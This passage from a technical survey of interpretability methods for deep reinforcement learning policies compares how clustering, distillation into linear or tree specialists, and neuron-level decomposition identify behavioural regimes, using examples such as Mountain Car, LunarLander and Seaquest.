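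The maps also had practical weaknesses. A t-SNE map can change noticeably from one run to the next, the standard algorithm has no rule for placing a new state on an existing map, and someone has to label the groups. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) addresses these problems by building dimensionality reduction and clustering into the agent's network and training them along with it. It uses Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels automatically. Procgen suits this work better than Atari because situations with the same meaning can look quite different from level to level, so a cluster that groups them is less likely to reflect the pixels alone. The drawback is that the method no longer examines a finished policy, and a network trained with a clustering module may organise its states differently from one trained without it.

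### Trajectories through a Mountain Car network

Remman and Lekkas studied only trained policies and clustered whole stretches of a trajectory instead of single states. Their paper, *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, uses a version of Mountain Car in which the agent can choose how hard to accelerate. They changed the reward to −1 per step and 100 for reaching the goal, so a higher return always means a faster trip. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and ran it from 100 starting states spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities.

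At every step, they recorded the 64 activations of the second-to-last layer. Many of these were constant or closely correlated with others, and 13 combinations of them accounted for about 99.9% of the variance. The researchers therefore reduced the activations to 13 dimensions using PaCMAP, which tries to preserve both the close neighbourhoods and the overall layout of the data. If d is the squared distance between two points after the reduction, PaCMAP minimises a weighted sum of three kinds of terms:

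- d/(10 + d) for pairs that were close neighbours in the original data,
- d/(10,000 + d) for pairs that were moderately close,
- 1/(1 + d) for pairs that were not neighbours.

The terms for close and moderately close pairs grow with distance, so minimising them pulls the points together, while the last term pushes points apart. At d = 990, the term for close pairs is already 0.99 and can hardly grow further, whereas the term for moderately close pairs is only 0.09. The latter term therefore keeps pulling pairs together at long range, which preserves the overall layout.

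The clustering algorithm, TRACLUS, cuts each trajectory into line segments at the points where the trajectory changes sharply. It then compares segments by the gaps between them and the angle between their directions, and forms a cluster wherever enough segments lie close together. Because direction counts, two paths that cross the same area in opposite directions can end up in different clusters. TRACLUS classified many segments as noise, so Remman and Lekkas added a step that assigns each of these to the cluster with the nearest segments.

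Without PaCMAP, the procedure produced 17 clusters, some of which mixed several behaviours. One contained states in which the car accelerated right while moving right, and others in which it accelerated left while moving in either direction. With PaCMAP, the procedure produced 42 clusters, most of which looked more uniform. The researchers judged this by eye, and they also chose PaCMAP's most important setting by comparing plots. Forty-two seems a lot for a task on which Li and colleagues copied a DQN with a one-line rule, although that was a different network with a simpler set of actions.

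Remman and Lekkas then examined states where the car has barely enough energy, or not quite enough, to climb straight to the goal. Two episodes began in the same cluster, in which the policy accelerates right as if to climb the hill. In one of them, the car soon reversed to take a run-up. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the initial push to the right was a mistake in that episode. They restarted the car from the same state, at position −0.35 and velocity 0.028, and forced it to accelerate left for one step before returning control to the policy. The return rose from 17 to 22, which means the car reached the goal five steps sooner.

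In another cluster, the policy was switching the car's direction of acceleration. The researchers suspected that this switch wasted time in an episode that started at rest at position −0.7, so they forced the car to accelerate right for the first three steps. The return rose from 37 to 41.

These experiments show that the policy acted poorly in two starting states. They are weaker evidence about regimes in the network, because the researchers overrode the actions without changing the activations or weights. The same changes would have improved the return however the network chose its actions. Remman and Lekkas acknowledge that someone who knew Mountain Car well could have found the mistakes without the clusters. The clusters do suggest a possible explanation for the mistakes. The network's activations were similar at the start of an episode that needed a run-up and at the start of one that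 began with the same push uphill, so the network may not have separated the two cases clearly enough.

### Finding behaviours in recordings

Regimes can also be identified without the network. In offline reinforcement learning, researchers work with a fixed set of recorded trajectories without interacting with the task, and they often don't have the network that produced the recordings.

Deshmukh and colleagues, in *Trajectory-Based Explainability Framework for Offline RL*, explain an agent's decisions by tracing them to its training data. They encode the recorded trajectories, form sets of them, and estimate how sensitive a decision is to each set. However, a trajectory may contain many different behaviours, so identifying the trajectory that influenced a decision doesn't show which part of it mattered.

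Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look for units longer than a step and shorter than an episode. They start with a vector-quantised variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), a network that compresses data into a limited set of codes. An encoder turns a sequence of states and actions into vectors, and the VQ-VAE replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. If the codebook contained only (0, 0) and (1, 1), the vector (0.8, 0.9) would become (1, 1). A decoder then tries to reconstruct the sequence from the codes, so the codes must retain what matters about it. The encoder and decoder are both transformers, which can relate each step to others in the sequence, so a code can reflect what the agent has been doing as well as its current state.

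The codes then become the nodes of a graph. The similarity of two codes depends on how often the recordings pass from one to the other and how close their vectors are, and a weight λ balances these two factors. Spectral clustering, which SpRAy also applies to heat maps, divides the graph into groups of codes. Each group represents a behaviour, so a trajectory becomes a series of segments with different behaviours.

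Finally, the researchers train one policy for each cluster by behaviour cloning. To explain an action, they compare it with each cloned policy's prediction and attribute it to the cluster whose prediction is closest, as measured by the usual cloning losses. In the steering example, one clone might have learned a = g from states where the hazard is far away, and another a = g − 4c + 2 from states where it is close. In the state (0.5, 0.9), they predict 0.5 and −1.1. The recorded action is −1.1, so the method attributes it to the behaviour of avoiding the hazard.

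Rishav and colleagues evaluated the method in four offline environments, including HalfCheetah (a simulated two-legged runner), MiniGrid (a grid world with two goals and lava) and Seaquest. The settings and behaviours below come from these three.

| Environment | Codes | λ | Clusters | Some of the behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.7 | 10 | Running on the hind legs, bounding, falling and recovering |
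| MiniGrid | 16 | 0.4 | 12 | Crossing lava, approaching a goal, running into a wall |
| Seaquest | 128 | 0.6 | 10 | Filling oxygen, firing from one spot, moving left |

The researchers report that the method outperformed trajectory-level baselines in fidelity, cluster coherence and human preference. They also report that the attributions made sense when checked against the recordings. In Seaquest, for instance, the method consistently assigned shooting sequences to the shooting cluster.

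The clusters are less impressive than the comparison suggests. Of the ten in Seaquest, three are labelled "exploration variety", one is a transition stage, and one consists of moments when the agent gets killed. Three more are moving down, moving right and moving left. These last three nearly name the action, so attributing a move to the right to the cluster "moving right" is open to Bekkemoen and Langseth's objection to grouping by action. In MiniGrid, there were only 16 codes for 12 clusters, so at least eight clusters must consist of a single code. The graph step can't have changed much, and the result depended mostly on the codebook.

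Rishav and colleagues chose λ so that people could interpret the clusters, and note that other values might also yield clusters that show some form of behaviour. This is sensible for an explanation tool, but it means the number of clusters depends partly on what people find readable. They also say that segmentation becomes less distinct when behaviours overlap or change frequently, as in HalfCheetah, and that some clusters are hard to verify by eye.

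### From recordings back to the network

A method that works only from recordings would give the same result for any two networks that produced the same recordings. The taxi-driving clones in the study by Gross and colleagues behaved identically, so they would all yield the same clusters, although they had not learned the same function. Neither high fidelity to recorded actions nor the preferences of people who look at the clusters can distinguish between such networks.

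Recordings can also leave it unclear how many policies there were. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to sort trajectories by the policy that generated them. Its main algorithm, PG-Kmeans, trains a cloned policy for each cluster, reassigns every trajectory to the clone most likely to have produced it, and repeats these steps. The process provably stops after a finite number of rounds, but the resulting clusters may not correspond to real policies. Suppose the steering vehicle made some trips on which the hazard stayed far away and others on which it was always close. Two clones, a = g and a = g − 4c + 2, would reproduce all these trips perfectly, but so would the original formula, the single policy that produced them.

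The opposite error is also possible. "Mixed" recordings, such as the Seaquest set, usually come from an agent that was still learning. Its weights changed as the data accumulated, so one behaviour cluster can contain actions from many versions of the network. Some of these actions may not reflect any version's value estimates, because a DQN in training takes some actions at random to explore. Rishav and colleagues attribute their many exploration clusters to this kind of data.

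Agreement between methods is only limited evidence of how a network is organised. Filling oxygen appears as a cluster in the recordings of Seaquest, as an option in the DQN that Zahavy and colleagues mapped, and as the focus of one of the two channels in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*. Because three different analyses of different agents picked out this behaviour, it is unlikely to be an accident of any one algorithm. But a submarine that never refills its oxygen can't survive for long, so almost any agent that plays tolerably well would learn to refill it, however its network is organised.

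Activations give researchers a more direct view of the network than recordings of behaviour do, and they suggest experiments that recordings alone could not. For example, Remman and Lekkas could have taken the state where the Mountain Car policy mistakenly pushed right and replaced its activations with those from a state where the policy accelerates left. Replacing the whole layer would simply copy the other state's action, so it would be more informative to replace only the few activations that distinguish the two clusters. If the car then accelerated left, those activations would have a causal role in choosing between the behaviours.

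## The view that a decomposition is good if its specialists reproduce the policy

An engineer who plans to replace a trained network with something simpler wants a controller that people can read, that a verification program can check, or that runs on a cheap chip. For this purpose, a regime is any set of states in which a simple specialist can stand in for the network. The engineer can draw the boundaries wherever they keep the specialists simple, and has little reason to ask which activations switch the network between behaviours.

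The steering policy splits perfectly by this standard. One specialist computes a = g, the other computes a = g − 4c + 2, and the router picks the second when c is above 0.5. Together they match the original formula in every state, and a person can check each piece by hand.

This view is most convincing when the specialists replace the original network. If they steer a vehicle, for example, a person can read them to learn exactly how it will steer, and it no longer matters how the network did it. If the network stays in control and the specialists only serve to explain it, the reader has to rely on the two agreeing in states that nobody has tested. Many papers address both uses, and the same result can be favorable for one and unfavorable for the other.

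### A gate over decision trees

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of tests, usually on one feature at a time. Its boundaries then run parallel to the axes, so it needs many small steps to follow a slanted line. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a grid on which the best policy is to go left below the diagonal and right above it. A tree needed 9 nodes to copy this policy on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 nodes on a 10 × 10 grid. The paper's mixture of expert trees needed one slanted line and two experts on every grid, one always going left and the other always going right.

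The slanted line comes from the gate. The gate scores each expert with a weighted sum of the state's features, then turns the scores into mixture weights, which here apply to the experts' action probabilities.

Training alternates between the experts and the gate because each depends on the other. For each recorded state, the algorithm computes how responsible each expert is for it. Suppose the gate gives two experts weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the experts assign probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 to the teacher's action. Multiplying each weight by its probability gives 0.12 and 0.36, and dividing these by their sum gives responsibilities of 0.25 and 0.75. The algorithm then fits a new tree for each expert, weighting each state by that expert's responsibility, and adjusts the gate towards the same proportions. An expert that copies the teacher slightly better in some area gets more of that area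 in the next round. The regimes result from this division of states among the experts, and the teacher's network influences them only through its actions.

Vasic and colleagues also tested a variant that uses only the expert with the largest gate weight. It performs about as well, since training tends to give each area to a single expert, and it makes verification practical. The exponential function in the gate is difficult for automated provers, but the expert with the largest score always has the largest weight, so a prover only has to compare linear scores. For CartPole, the researchers wrote the copy and a linear approximation of the cart's physics as a logical formula. They then had the theorem prover Z3 search for a starting state from which the pole would tip too far within ten steps. Every copy they tested passed, and each check took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds with two experts and up to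 336 seconds with eight. The guarantee covers only ten steps, while an episode in their version of CartPole lasts up to 200, and it does not carry over from the copy to the teacher.

The best CartPole copies had two experts that were not really trees at all, as each had a single fixed action. One such copy amounts to pushing right if

2.18x + 7.22ẋ + 20.64θ + 25.33θ̇ > −1

and left otherwise. The best copies agreed with the teacher more than 99% of the time, and all four signs match those in the rule that Li and colleagues derived from a different network. As a decomposition, however, this copy is empty. Its two regimes are the states where the policy pushes left and the states where it pushes right, which is the kind of grouping that Bekkemoen and Langseth reject as circular. The gate has become the whole policy, and the specialists contribute nothing.

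### Linear specialists in cells

A specialist with one fixed action is of little use when the actions are continuous, such as the force applied to a car. A linear function is the natural next step. All three methods by Deproost and co-workers use one in each regime, but they differ in how they define the regimes.

*Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* divides the state space into Voronoi cells. Each cell has a stored state, called its codeword, and contains every state closer to this codeword than to any other. The algorithm starts with a single cell. It runs the teacher, passes each state and action to the specialist with the nearest codeword, and trains the specialists to reduce their squared error. From time to time it also retraces an episode and tracks the average error since the agent entered the current cell. If the average exceeds a limit at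 a state far enough from the codeword, that state becomes the codeword of a new cell.

The algorithm also merges neighbouring cells if their specialists are nearly the same, meaning that the largest difference between corresponding coefficients is within a threshold. In the steering example, one specialist has coefficients (1, 0, 0) for g, c and the constant, and the other has (1, −4, 2). The largest difference is 4, far above the thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 used in the experiments, so the two cells would stay separate.

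A nearest-codeword router is easy to describe, but it combines features that the policy treats separately. Codewords at (0, 0.2) and (0, 0.8) would correctly put the boundary at c = 0.5, but moving the second codeword to (1, 0.8) would tilt it. The state (0, 0.9) is dangerously close to the hazard. This method measures distance by adding up the differences in each feature, so that state would be 0.7 from the first codeword and 1.1 from the second. The router would therefore choose a = g, and the vehicle would drive straight on when it should steer at −1.6. More cells could repair the boundary, but there would be more specialists to read.

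Something similar may have happened on SimpleGoal, a task in which an agent crosses a square to reach a goal while avoiding a pitfall in the middle. The copies had an average return of 12.7, compared with the teacher's 16.6. Most episodes went well, but about 14% had unusually low returns that averaged −8, close to the penalty of −10 for entering the pitfall. In several states near the pitfall, the copy that the researchers plotted failed to steer around it.

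The first method treats errors of the same size as equally serious everywhere. The critic-driven version by Deproost and colleagues also considers how much harm an error does, using the teacher's critic, the network that learned to estimate Q-values while the teacher trained. In each cell, the algorithm takes the states that are far from the codeword and ranks them by the critic's estimate for the specialist's action. It groups the lowest-ranked states with k-means, choosing the number of groups by silhouette score, and makes the centres of these groups the new codewords.

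The ranking does not distinguish bad actions from states that are bad whatever the agent does, because both can produce low Q-values. Suppose the specialist's action is worth 4 in a state where the best action is worth 10, while every action in another state is worth 2. The algorithm would place a new cell near the second state, where no specialist could do better. Subtracting the state's value before ranking would avoid this.

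To see whether the critic helped, the researchers compared their critic-driven method with a version that placed new cells at random. On LunarLander, random placement earned a slightly higher return (160.8 versus 154.8) but used 152 cells instead of about 56. On BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task, the critic-driven version earned 226.0 with about 117 cells, while random placement earned 195.1 with about 364. The critic's clearest benefit is therefore to reduce the number of specialists needed. On BipedalWalker, however, both versions fell well short of the teacher's return of 313.0.

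On Mountain Car, one run found only three specialists, with x as the position, v as the velocity and F as the force:

| Codeword (x, v) | Specialist |
|---|---|
| (−0.880, 0.002) | F = −8.972x + 30.034v − 6.660 |
| (−0.573, 0.000) | F = −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567 |
| (−0.175, 0.044) | F = 1.000 |

A car standing still at x = −0.5 is in the middle cell, where the force is 0.923 − 1.567 = −0.644, so the car reverses up the left slope. In the left cell, the force becomes positive once the car is high enough, and the car rolls down again. It returns to the middle cell moving right, and at x = −0.5 any velocity above about 0.016 makes the force positive there too. In the last cell, the car accelerates right at full force. A reader can follow the strategy from these three lines alone, which is the kind of result that proponents of this view hope for.

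### Straight cuts instead of cells

A nearest-codeword boundary depends on where the surrounding codewords are, so a person cannot easily describe one region on its own. Deproost, Asadi and Nowé (2026), in *Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning for Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies*, replaced the cells with a chain of straight cuts. They first fit one linear specialist to all the data. They then use the critic to label each state adequate or inadequate according to the ratio Q(s, a)/V(s), where a is the specialist's action. Next, they train a support vector machine, an algorithm that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to distinguish the two kinds of state. The states labelled inadequate form the data for the next specialist, and the process repeats down to a maximum depth.

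Dividing by V(s) addresses the problem of bad states only if values are positive. If the state is worth −10 and the specialist's action is worth −20, the ratio is 2, so an action twice as bad as average is scored as better than average.

On LunarLander, the only task in the paper, the method used exactly 10 specialists in the published results, probably because of the depth limit. This is 82.1% fewer than the average of 55.9 that the critic-driven cells needed. The average return was 166.3, which is 7.4% higher than with the cells and 2.8% higher than the teacher's. These gains are less certain than the reduction in specialists, because they amount to 11.5 and 4.5 points, while the reported spread of the new copies' returns is about 31 points.

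*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) also uses straight cuts but chooses them more directly. For each candidate cut, its algorithm fits a separate linear regression on either side and adds the two squared errors, weighted by the number of states. It starts from many random cuts and refines the best one. In the steering example, a cut at c = 0.5 leaves no error on either side, while a cut at 0.7 leaves a bend on one side that no linear function can fit. Such a search would therefore find the two specialists using no information about the network except its actions.

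After building a tree of such cuts, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues remove features that hardly matter and merge adjacent regions if a single regression fits both well enough. On Mountain Car, only two linear rules remained, and they achieved the same reward as the teacher. The researchers tested nine tasks, the largest being HalfCheetah, with 17 features and 6 action dimensions. Their copies generally matched or outperformed the alternatives while using fewer parameters. Only on HalfCheetah did an alternative do better. This was Cubist, an older rule-learning program, and its slight advantage was not significant.

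### Splitting by feature instead of by state

The steering policy can also be divided without a router. One part computes u₁ = g, another computes u₂ = max(0, c − 0.5), and the action is u₁ − 4u₂. Both parts are active in every state, and together they reproduce the original policy exactly. The version with two specialists and a router is just as exact, so comparing their actions cannot show that one split is more correct than the other. An advocate of this view can accept that, since either copy would steer the vehicle equally well, but reproducing the policy then cannot establish which parts the policy has.

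In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) split policies in this second way. They add a small layer just before the output of the teacher's network and train the teacher with PPO. For each neuron in that layer, they then train a separate small network to reproduce its output from the state. The copied policy combines these networks' outputs using the teacher's output weights. Since each part imitates a particular neuron, this method stays closer to the original network than the others do. However, the computation inside each small network is new, and the layer exists only because the researchers added it before training.

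In 16 tasks, the copies used about 11% of the teacher's parameters on average and usually earned within 5 to 9% of its return. The exception was Acrobot, where the copies earned −76.8 and the teacher earned −61.6. A single clone the size of one small network often failed completely. On BipedalWalker, for example, it earned −14, while the group of four networks earned 281. The group had more parameters in total than the clone, so the comparison does not show that splitting a network is better than using a somewhat larger one. Dey and colleagues kept the clone small because they assumed larger networks would be too unwieldy to verify.

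For verification, they divide the state space into boxes and use the program Sherlock to compute which actions are possible in each. For Mountain Car, they used 252 rectangles of position and velocity, and could further divide any rectangle with more than one possible action. The copy's small size also helps it run on limited hardware. On an Arduino Uno, a very small and cheap computer, the teacher for LunarLander did not fit in memory, while the copy needed 751 bytes and about 3 milliseconds per step.

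The table compares the methods whose number of parts is known. The figures for the critic-driven cells are averages over 20 runs. For the cells split by error, the number of parts comes from one plotted policy, but the returns are averages over many copies.

| Method | Task | Parts | Copy's return | Teacher's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoËT | CartPole | 2 | 200 | 200 |
| Cells, split by error | SimpleGoal | 13 | 12.7 | 16.6 |
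| Cells, split by error | Mountain Car | 32 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| Cells, critic-driven | SimpleGoal | 3.6 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Cells, critic-driven | Mountain Car | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Cells, critic-driven | LunarLander | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Cells, critic-driven | BipedalWalker | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 |
| Support-vector cuts | LunarLander | 10 | 166.3 | 161.8 |
| MAGNets | LunarLander | 3 | 231 | 251 |
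| MAGNets | BipedalWalker | 4 | 281 | 294 |

Research groups use different teachers, so each copy is best compared with its own teacher. On BipedalWalker, the linear cells lost 28% of their teacher's return and the small networks lost about 4% of theirs. This may be because the small networks are nonlinear and each was trained on all the states, whereas each linear specialist was trained only on the data in its own cell.

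### Choosing which mistakes to avoid

If a simple model can't copy the whole policy, another option is to keep a single model and choose the states where it must be accurate. Viper, the tree-learning algorithm that Vasic and colleagues built on, weights each state by the difference between its highest and lowest Q-values, so in CartPole, states with a tipping pole appear more often in the training data than states with the pole upright.

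Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, apply a similar idea to a single interpretable policy, such as a linear one. They use the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the expert's usual behaviour in that state. In their example of a trader, the price barely moves most of the time, so buying or not makes little difference. At a few moments the price moves sharply, and a simple copy of the expert has to choose the right action then, even if it is wrong elsewhere.

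The method rests on a lower bound on how much return the copy can lose:

J(copy) − J(expert) ≥ A − γD² / [2(1 − γ)³]

Here, J is a policy's expected return, A is the average advantage of the copy's actions in the states the expert visits, and D measures the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state. The first term favours actions that earn as much as the expert's, and the second favours staying close to the expert everywhere.

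The bound is a weak guarantee. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier of D² is 495,000. If rewards are at most 1, the return can't exceed 100, but a difference of 0.1 gives a possible loss of 4,950. The bound is more useful for deciding what the training loss should contain. Dispoto and colleagues replace D² with a sum of squared differences over all states and actions and optimise both terms together. They report that the result can outperform ordinary behaviour cloning, particularly on complex tasks such as trading.

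A single weighted model removes the need to decide where regimes begin and end, but it loses accuracy in the less important states. This is acceptable for a controller but a drawback in an explanation, because a reader can't tell from the model which of its decisions match the expert's.

### When the copy is in control

Any cloned policy can drift into states that its teacher never visited (distribution shift), and a split policy can also make routing errors. Suppose the steering router learned a threshold of 0.6 instead of 0.5. At c = 0.59, the copy outputs g where the original outputs g − 0.36, so the vehicle starts to swerve late and may come closer to the hazard than the teacher ever did. If the recordings stop at c = 0.7, the second specialist has no examples for higher values of c. Its straight line happens to be right here, but it would be wrong if the original policy had another bend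 at 0.75.

The harm from a routing error depends on how much the specialists disagree at the boundary. The two steering specialists give the same action at c = 0.5, so a small error there does little harm. But if a policy switches abruptly from full left to full right, even a slight misplacement of the boundary reverses the action. The router also doesn't flag unfamiliar states, because every state has a nearest codeword or falls on one side of the cut, however far it is from the training data.

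In the support-vector method, routing errors can occur even on the teacher's own states. The critic's labels determine which states a deeper specialist trains on, but the support vector machine's predictions determine which specialist acts when the copy runs. Wherever a flat boundary cannot reproduce the labels, a specialist will act in states outside its training data. This may be one reason for the large spread in returns, though Deproost and colleagues did not test it.

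The usual remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which repeats the correction that the air hockey researchers applied once. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Run the current copy in the task and record the states it reaches.
2. Look up what the teacher would do in each of these states.
3. Add the states where the two actions differ significantly to the training data.
4. Train the copy again on all the data, and repeat until its performance stops improving or it agrees with the teacher.

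In the example with the late swerve, the first round would record states with c above 0.7, and the teacher would supply the right action for each. These states would also show that the router's threshold is too high. MoËT also includes DAgger. The three methods by Deproost and co-workers train only on states the teacher visited, which could explain part of the shortfall on BipedalWalker, where a small error in one step can make the robot fall.

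DAgger needs a teacher that can be queried at any time and a task in which the copy can safely make mistakes. Neither may be available for a financial or medical policy, so Dispoto and colleagues designed their method to work from a fixed set of recordings. Another partial remedy, which Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also use, is to add small random changes to the teacher's states and record the action it would choose in each changed state. This still requires access to the teacher, but the copy doesn't have to act.

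DAgger is useful for control, but it also makes the regimes a less direct description of the teacher's behaviour. Each round adds states from places where the copy did badly, and the algorithm redraws the boundaries to handle them. A regime in the final copy may therefore exist because earlier copies kept ending up there, even if the teacher never does.

### Copies that outscore their teachers

Vasic and colleagues' best copy of a LunarLander policy scored more than 260, compared with 190.9 for its teacher and about 215 for the best ordinary tree. They ran the selected copies again, and most of the best ones stayed best, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

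The copy's higher return means that it acts differently from its teacher in ways that affect the return, as did the logistic regression that outscored its DQN teacher on the same task. The most likely reason is that a simple specialist can't reproduce every irregularity in the teacher's behaviour, and some of these irregularities are mistakes. Viper's training loop, which MoËT adopts, adds to the effect because it produces many students and keeps the one with the highest return rather than the one most like the teacher.

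The quality of the teacher probably matters too. The LunarLander teachers whose copies outperformed them had returns of 161.8 and 190.9. The MAGNets teachers were stronger, with returns of 251 and 280 on two versions of the task, and their copies had lower returns, 231 and 260. The methods differ, so the pattern is only suggestive, but a weak teacher makes more mistakes that a copy can smooth away.

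A safety reviewer who reads the copy to learn about the network will miss the network's mistakes that the copy doesn't reproduce. Comparing returns isn't enough to detect these omissions, and Deproost and co-workers report returns for their three methods but not how often the copy's actions match the network's. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure the error in the actions separately and note that a lower error does not always lead to a higher return, since small deviations can accumulate over an episode.

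Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also used a copy to find the teacher's weaknesses. Many tasks are symmetrical, so a rule that works on one side should work in mirror image on the other. They mirrored rules from the copy and let them override the teacher in the corresponding states. If the return rose, the teacher had been acting poorly there. On Swimmer, their rules improved the return 61% of the time, by at most 4.2%. Like the forced actions in Remman and Lekkas's Mountain Car experiments, this method identifies poor decisions but not their cause in the network.

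### Counting what a person has to read

A method that chooses regimes for simplicity needs a way to measure it. Deproost and co-workers count specialists, which can be misleading because specialists differ in size. LunarLander has 8 features and 2 action dimensions, so a linear specialist has 18 coefficients, and its codeword adds 8 numbers. The 56 critic-driven cells therefore contain about 1,450 numbers. Ten specialists separated by nine straight cuts contain about 260, so the decomposition is also smaller when measured by the count of numbers.

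BipedalWalker has 24 features and 4 action dimensions, and the same calculation gives about 14,500 numbers for 117 cells. The network that Dey and colleagues trained on that task had 6,020 parameters, and their copy of it had about 1,230. Together, the linear cells are thus larger than a neural network for the same task, and they get less reward. A person can read one linear function more easily than even a small network, but nobody will read 117 of them with 25 coefficients for each action dimension. The researchers say it is hard to draw conclusions from their two-dimensional plot of the BipedalWalker cells, because 22 other features could explain the pattern.

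Lopez-Miguel and colleagues count the non-zero coefficients in the rules and cuts, plus the conditions that define the regions. This makes different kinds of model comparable, but a coefficient on velocity counts as much as one on an unnamed feature, even if the latter is harder to understand. They therefore also had six language models rate how understandable the copies were, using 15 questions. Their rules had better average scores than decision trees in seven of nine tasks. It remains open whether people would agree with the language models, as Lopez-Miguel and colleagues leave a human survey to future work. Deproost and colleagues also leave a user study to future work.

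### Specialists without a teacher, and specialists from attributions

Some researchers avoid the problem of fidelity by training a policy as a set of specialists from the start. Akrour and colleagues (2018), in *Regularizing Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction*, asked how well a policy can perform with a given number of linear sub-policies. They found that linear functions of the state are enough for many control problems if the agent also learns to divide the states into suitable clusters. A sub-policy acts until the next state falls outside its cluster, and then another takes over. A neural network assigns states to clusters, and Deproost and colleagues point out that this network is not readable, although the sub-policies are. The result supports the idea that simple specialists can be enough, but it doesn't show whether they can reproduce an existing network's policy, because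 there was no such network to compare them with.

This view could easily be combined with the view that attribution patterns reveal regimes, by training one specialist for each attribution cluster and a router to choose among them. No published study appears to have done this in full. The closest attempt is the test that assigned each ASAP group a single fixed action. Rishav and colleagues trained a full clone for each cluster, but they clustered recorded behaviour, not attributions. Bekkemoen and Langseth have since turned to distillation in *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (2025), so the gap may be closing.

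A fair comparison would fix the number and type of specialists and draw the regimes once by attribution and once by fit. The specialists for the regimes drawn by fit should copy the teacher's actions at least as well, because the algorithm chooses those regimes for that purpose. To be worth using, the attribution regimes would need another advantage, such as specialists that perform better in unfamiliar states or boundaries that correspond to something in the network.

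## The view that modules must be found in the network itself

A very small neural network can compute the steering policy, and a claim about how that network works can name particular neurons. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard kind of neuron, outputs its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Three of them are enough:

p = max(0, g), n = max(0, −g), h = max(0, c − 0.5)

The network then outputs a = p − n − 4h. To test whether the policy avoids hazards through neuron h, a researcher can change the weight −4 to zero. If it does, the action should change from −1.1 to 0.5 in the state (0.5, 0.9) and stay at 0.5 in the state (0.5, 0.2). If either prediction fails, the claim is wrong. A cluster of attribution maps or a fitted specialist gives no such prediction, because neither identifies which weights to change.

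Supporters of this view therefore need access to the network's weights, which the other views often don't require. They also have to accept that a given network may not have any modules.

Anyone reading weights also risks seeing what they expect to see. In the replication study *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, reads and edits the weights of small policies. One task is to repair a Mountain Car policy that never reaches the flag. A person who knows Mountain Car could plausibly describe such a network without looking at it, so the study includes untrained networks and networks with reordered hidden neurons as controls. Claude could recognise which inputs a policy depends on, but it relied on prior expectations when asked what data a network had been trained on.

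### Sub-policies inside a ReLU network

Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, decompose a trained policy using the on-off pattern of its ReLUs. Fixing neuron h off makes it always output 0, so the steering network computes a = g. Fixing h on makes it output c − 0.5 even when this is negative, so the network computes a = g − 4c + 2. Distillation could produce the same two linear specialists, but here they come from the network's own weights.

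In general, once every hidden neuron is fixed on or off, the network's output layer receives a linear function of the state. Alikhasi and Lelis arrange the possible on/off patterns in a tree that branches on one neuron at a time. Each node is a sub-policy in which some neurons are fixed and the rest work as usual.

Each neuron can be free, fixed on or fixed off, so a network with one hidden layer of d neurons has 3ᵈ sub-policies, including the original policy. The steering network has 27 and a network with six hidden neurons has 729, but one with 32 has almost two quadrillion. Alikhasi and Lelis used policy networks with six hidden neurons so that they could evaluate every sub-policy.

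They then turned the sub-policies into options by running each one for a fixed number of steps, trying every number up to the length of the longest recorded episode. To choose among these options, they used the Levin loss, which estimates how many steps an agent choosing at random would need to reproduce a successful trajectory. The loss is the trajectory's length divided by the probability of making all the right choices.

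If a trajectory has eight steps and the agent has three actions, the loss is 8 × 3⁸ = 52,488. An option that produces four correct steps at a time reduces the trajectory to two decisions, each with four choices, so the loss falls to 8 × 4² = 128. Adding a useless option would raise it to 8 × 5² = 200. The algorithm starts with no options, repeatedly adds the one that lowers the loss most, and stops when no addition lowers it further. It scores each option on tasks other than the one it came from, because a sub-policy will do well on its own task.

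In one experiment, the researchers extracted options from agents that had learned to cross small grids with a single wall. They gave the options to new agents in a larger grid with four rooms. When the start and the goal were in rooms that did not adjoin, only the agents with these options learned an optimal policy. In an example episode, the options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to 10. Another experiment used grids where moving one cell takes a particular sequence of four actions, and agents with the options learned fastest on the largest grid.

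The most relevant comparison applied the same selection procedure to whole policies only. These did well on the easiest four-room task and on a 4 × 4 grid but fell behind on the hardest tasks, so taking the networks apart did help. The learning curves somewhat overstate the performance of all the methods because they exclude the worst 20% of runs for each.

A sub-policy could be useful on a new task without describing anything the original policy does. Running a sub-policy means running the original network with some neurons forced on or off, which can change its output. With h fixed on, the steering network outputs 1.7 in the state (0.5, 0.2), where the original outputs 0.5. Nobody checked whether the original agent relied on the sub-policies for any stretch of its behaviour. Some selected options are also hard to name. For example, one option on a 5 × 5 grid almost completed the actions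 for moving up twice.

### Steering robots through single neurons

Neurons can also be matched to movements. *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2022) took the idea from experiments in which neuroscientists stimulated the motor cortex of primates and recorded the resulting movements. The method runs a trained policy for a few episodes and records the output of every hidden neuron, along with quantities such as the robot's speed and yaw (the direction it faces).

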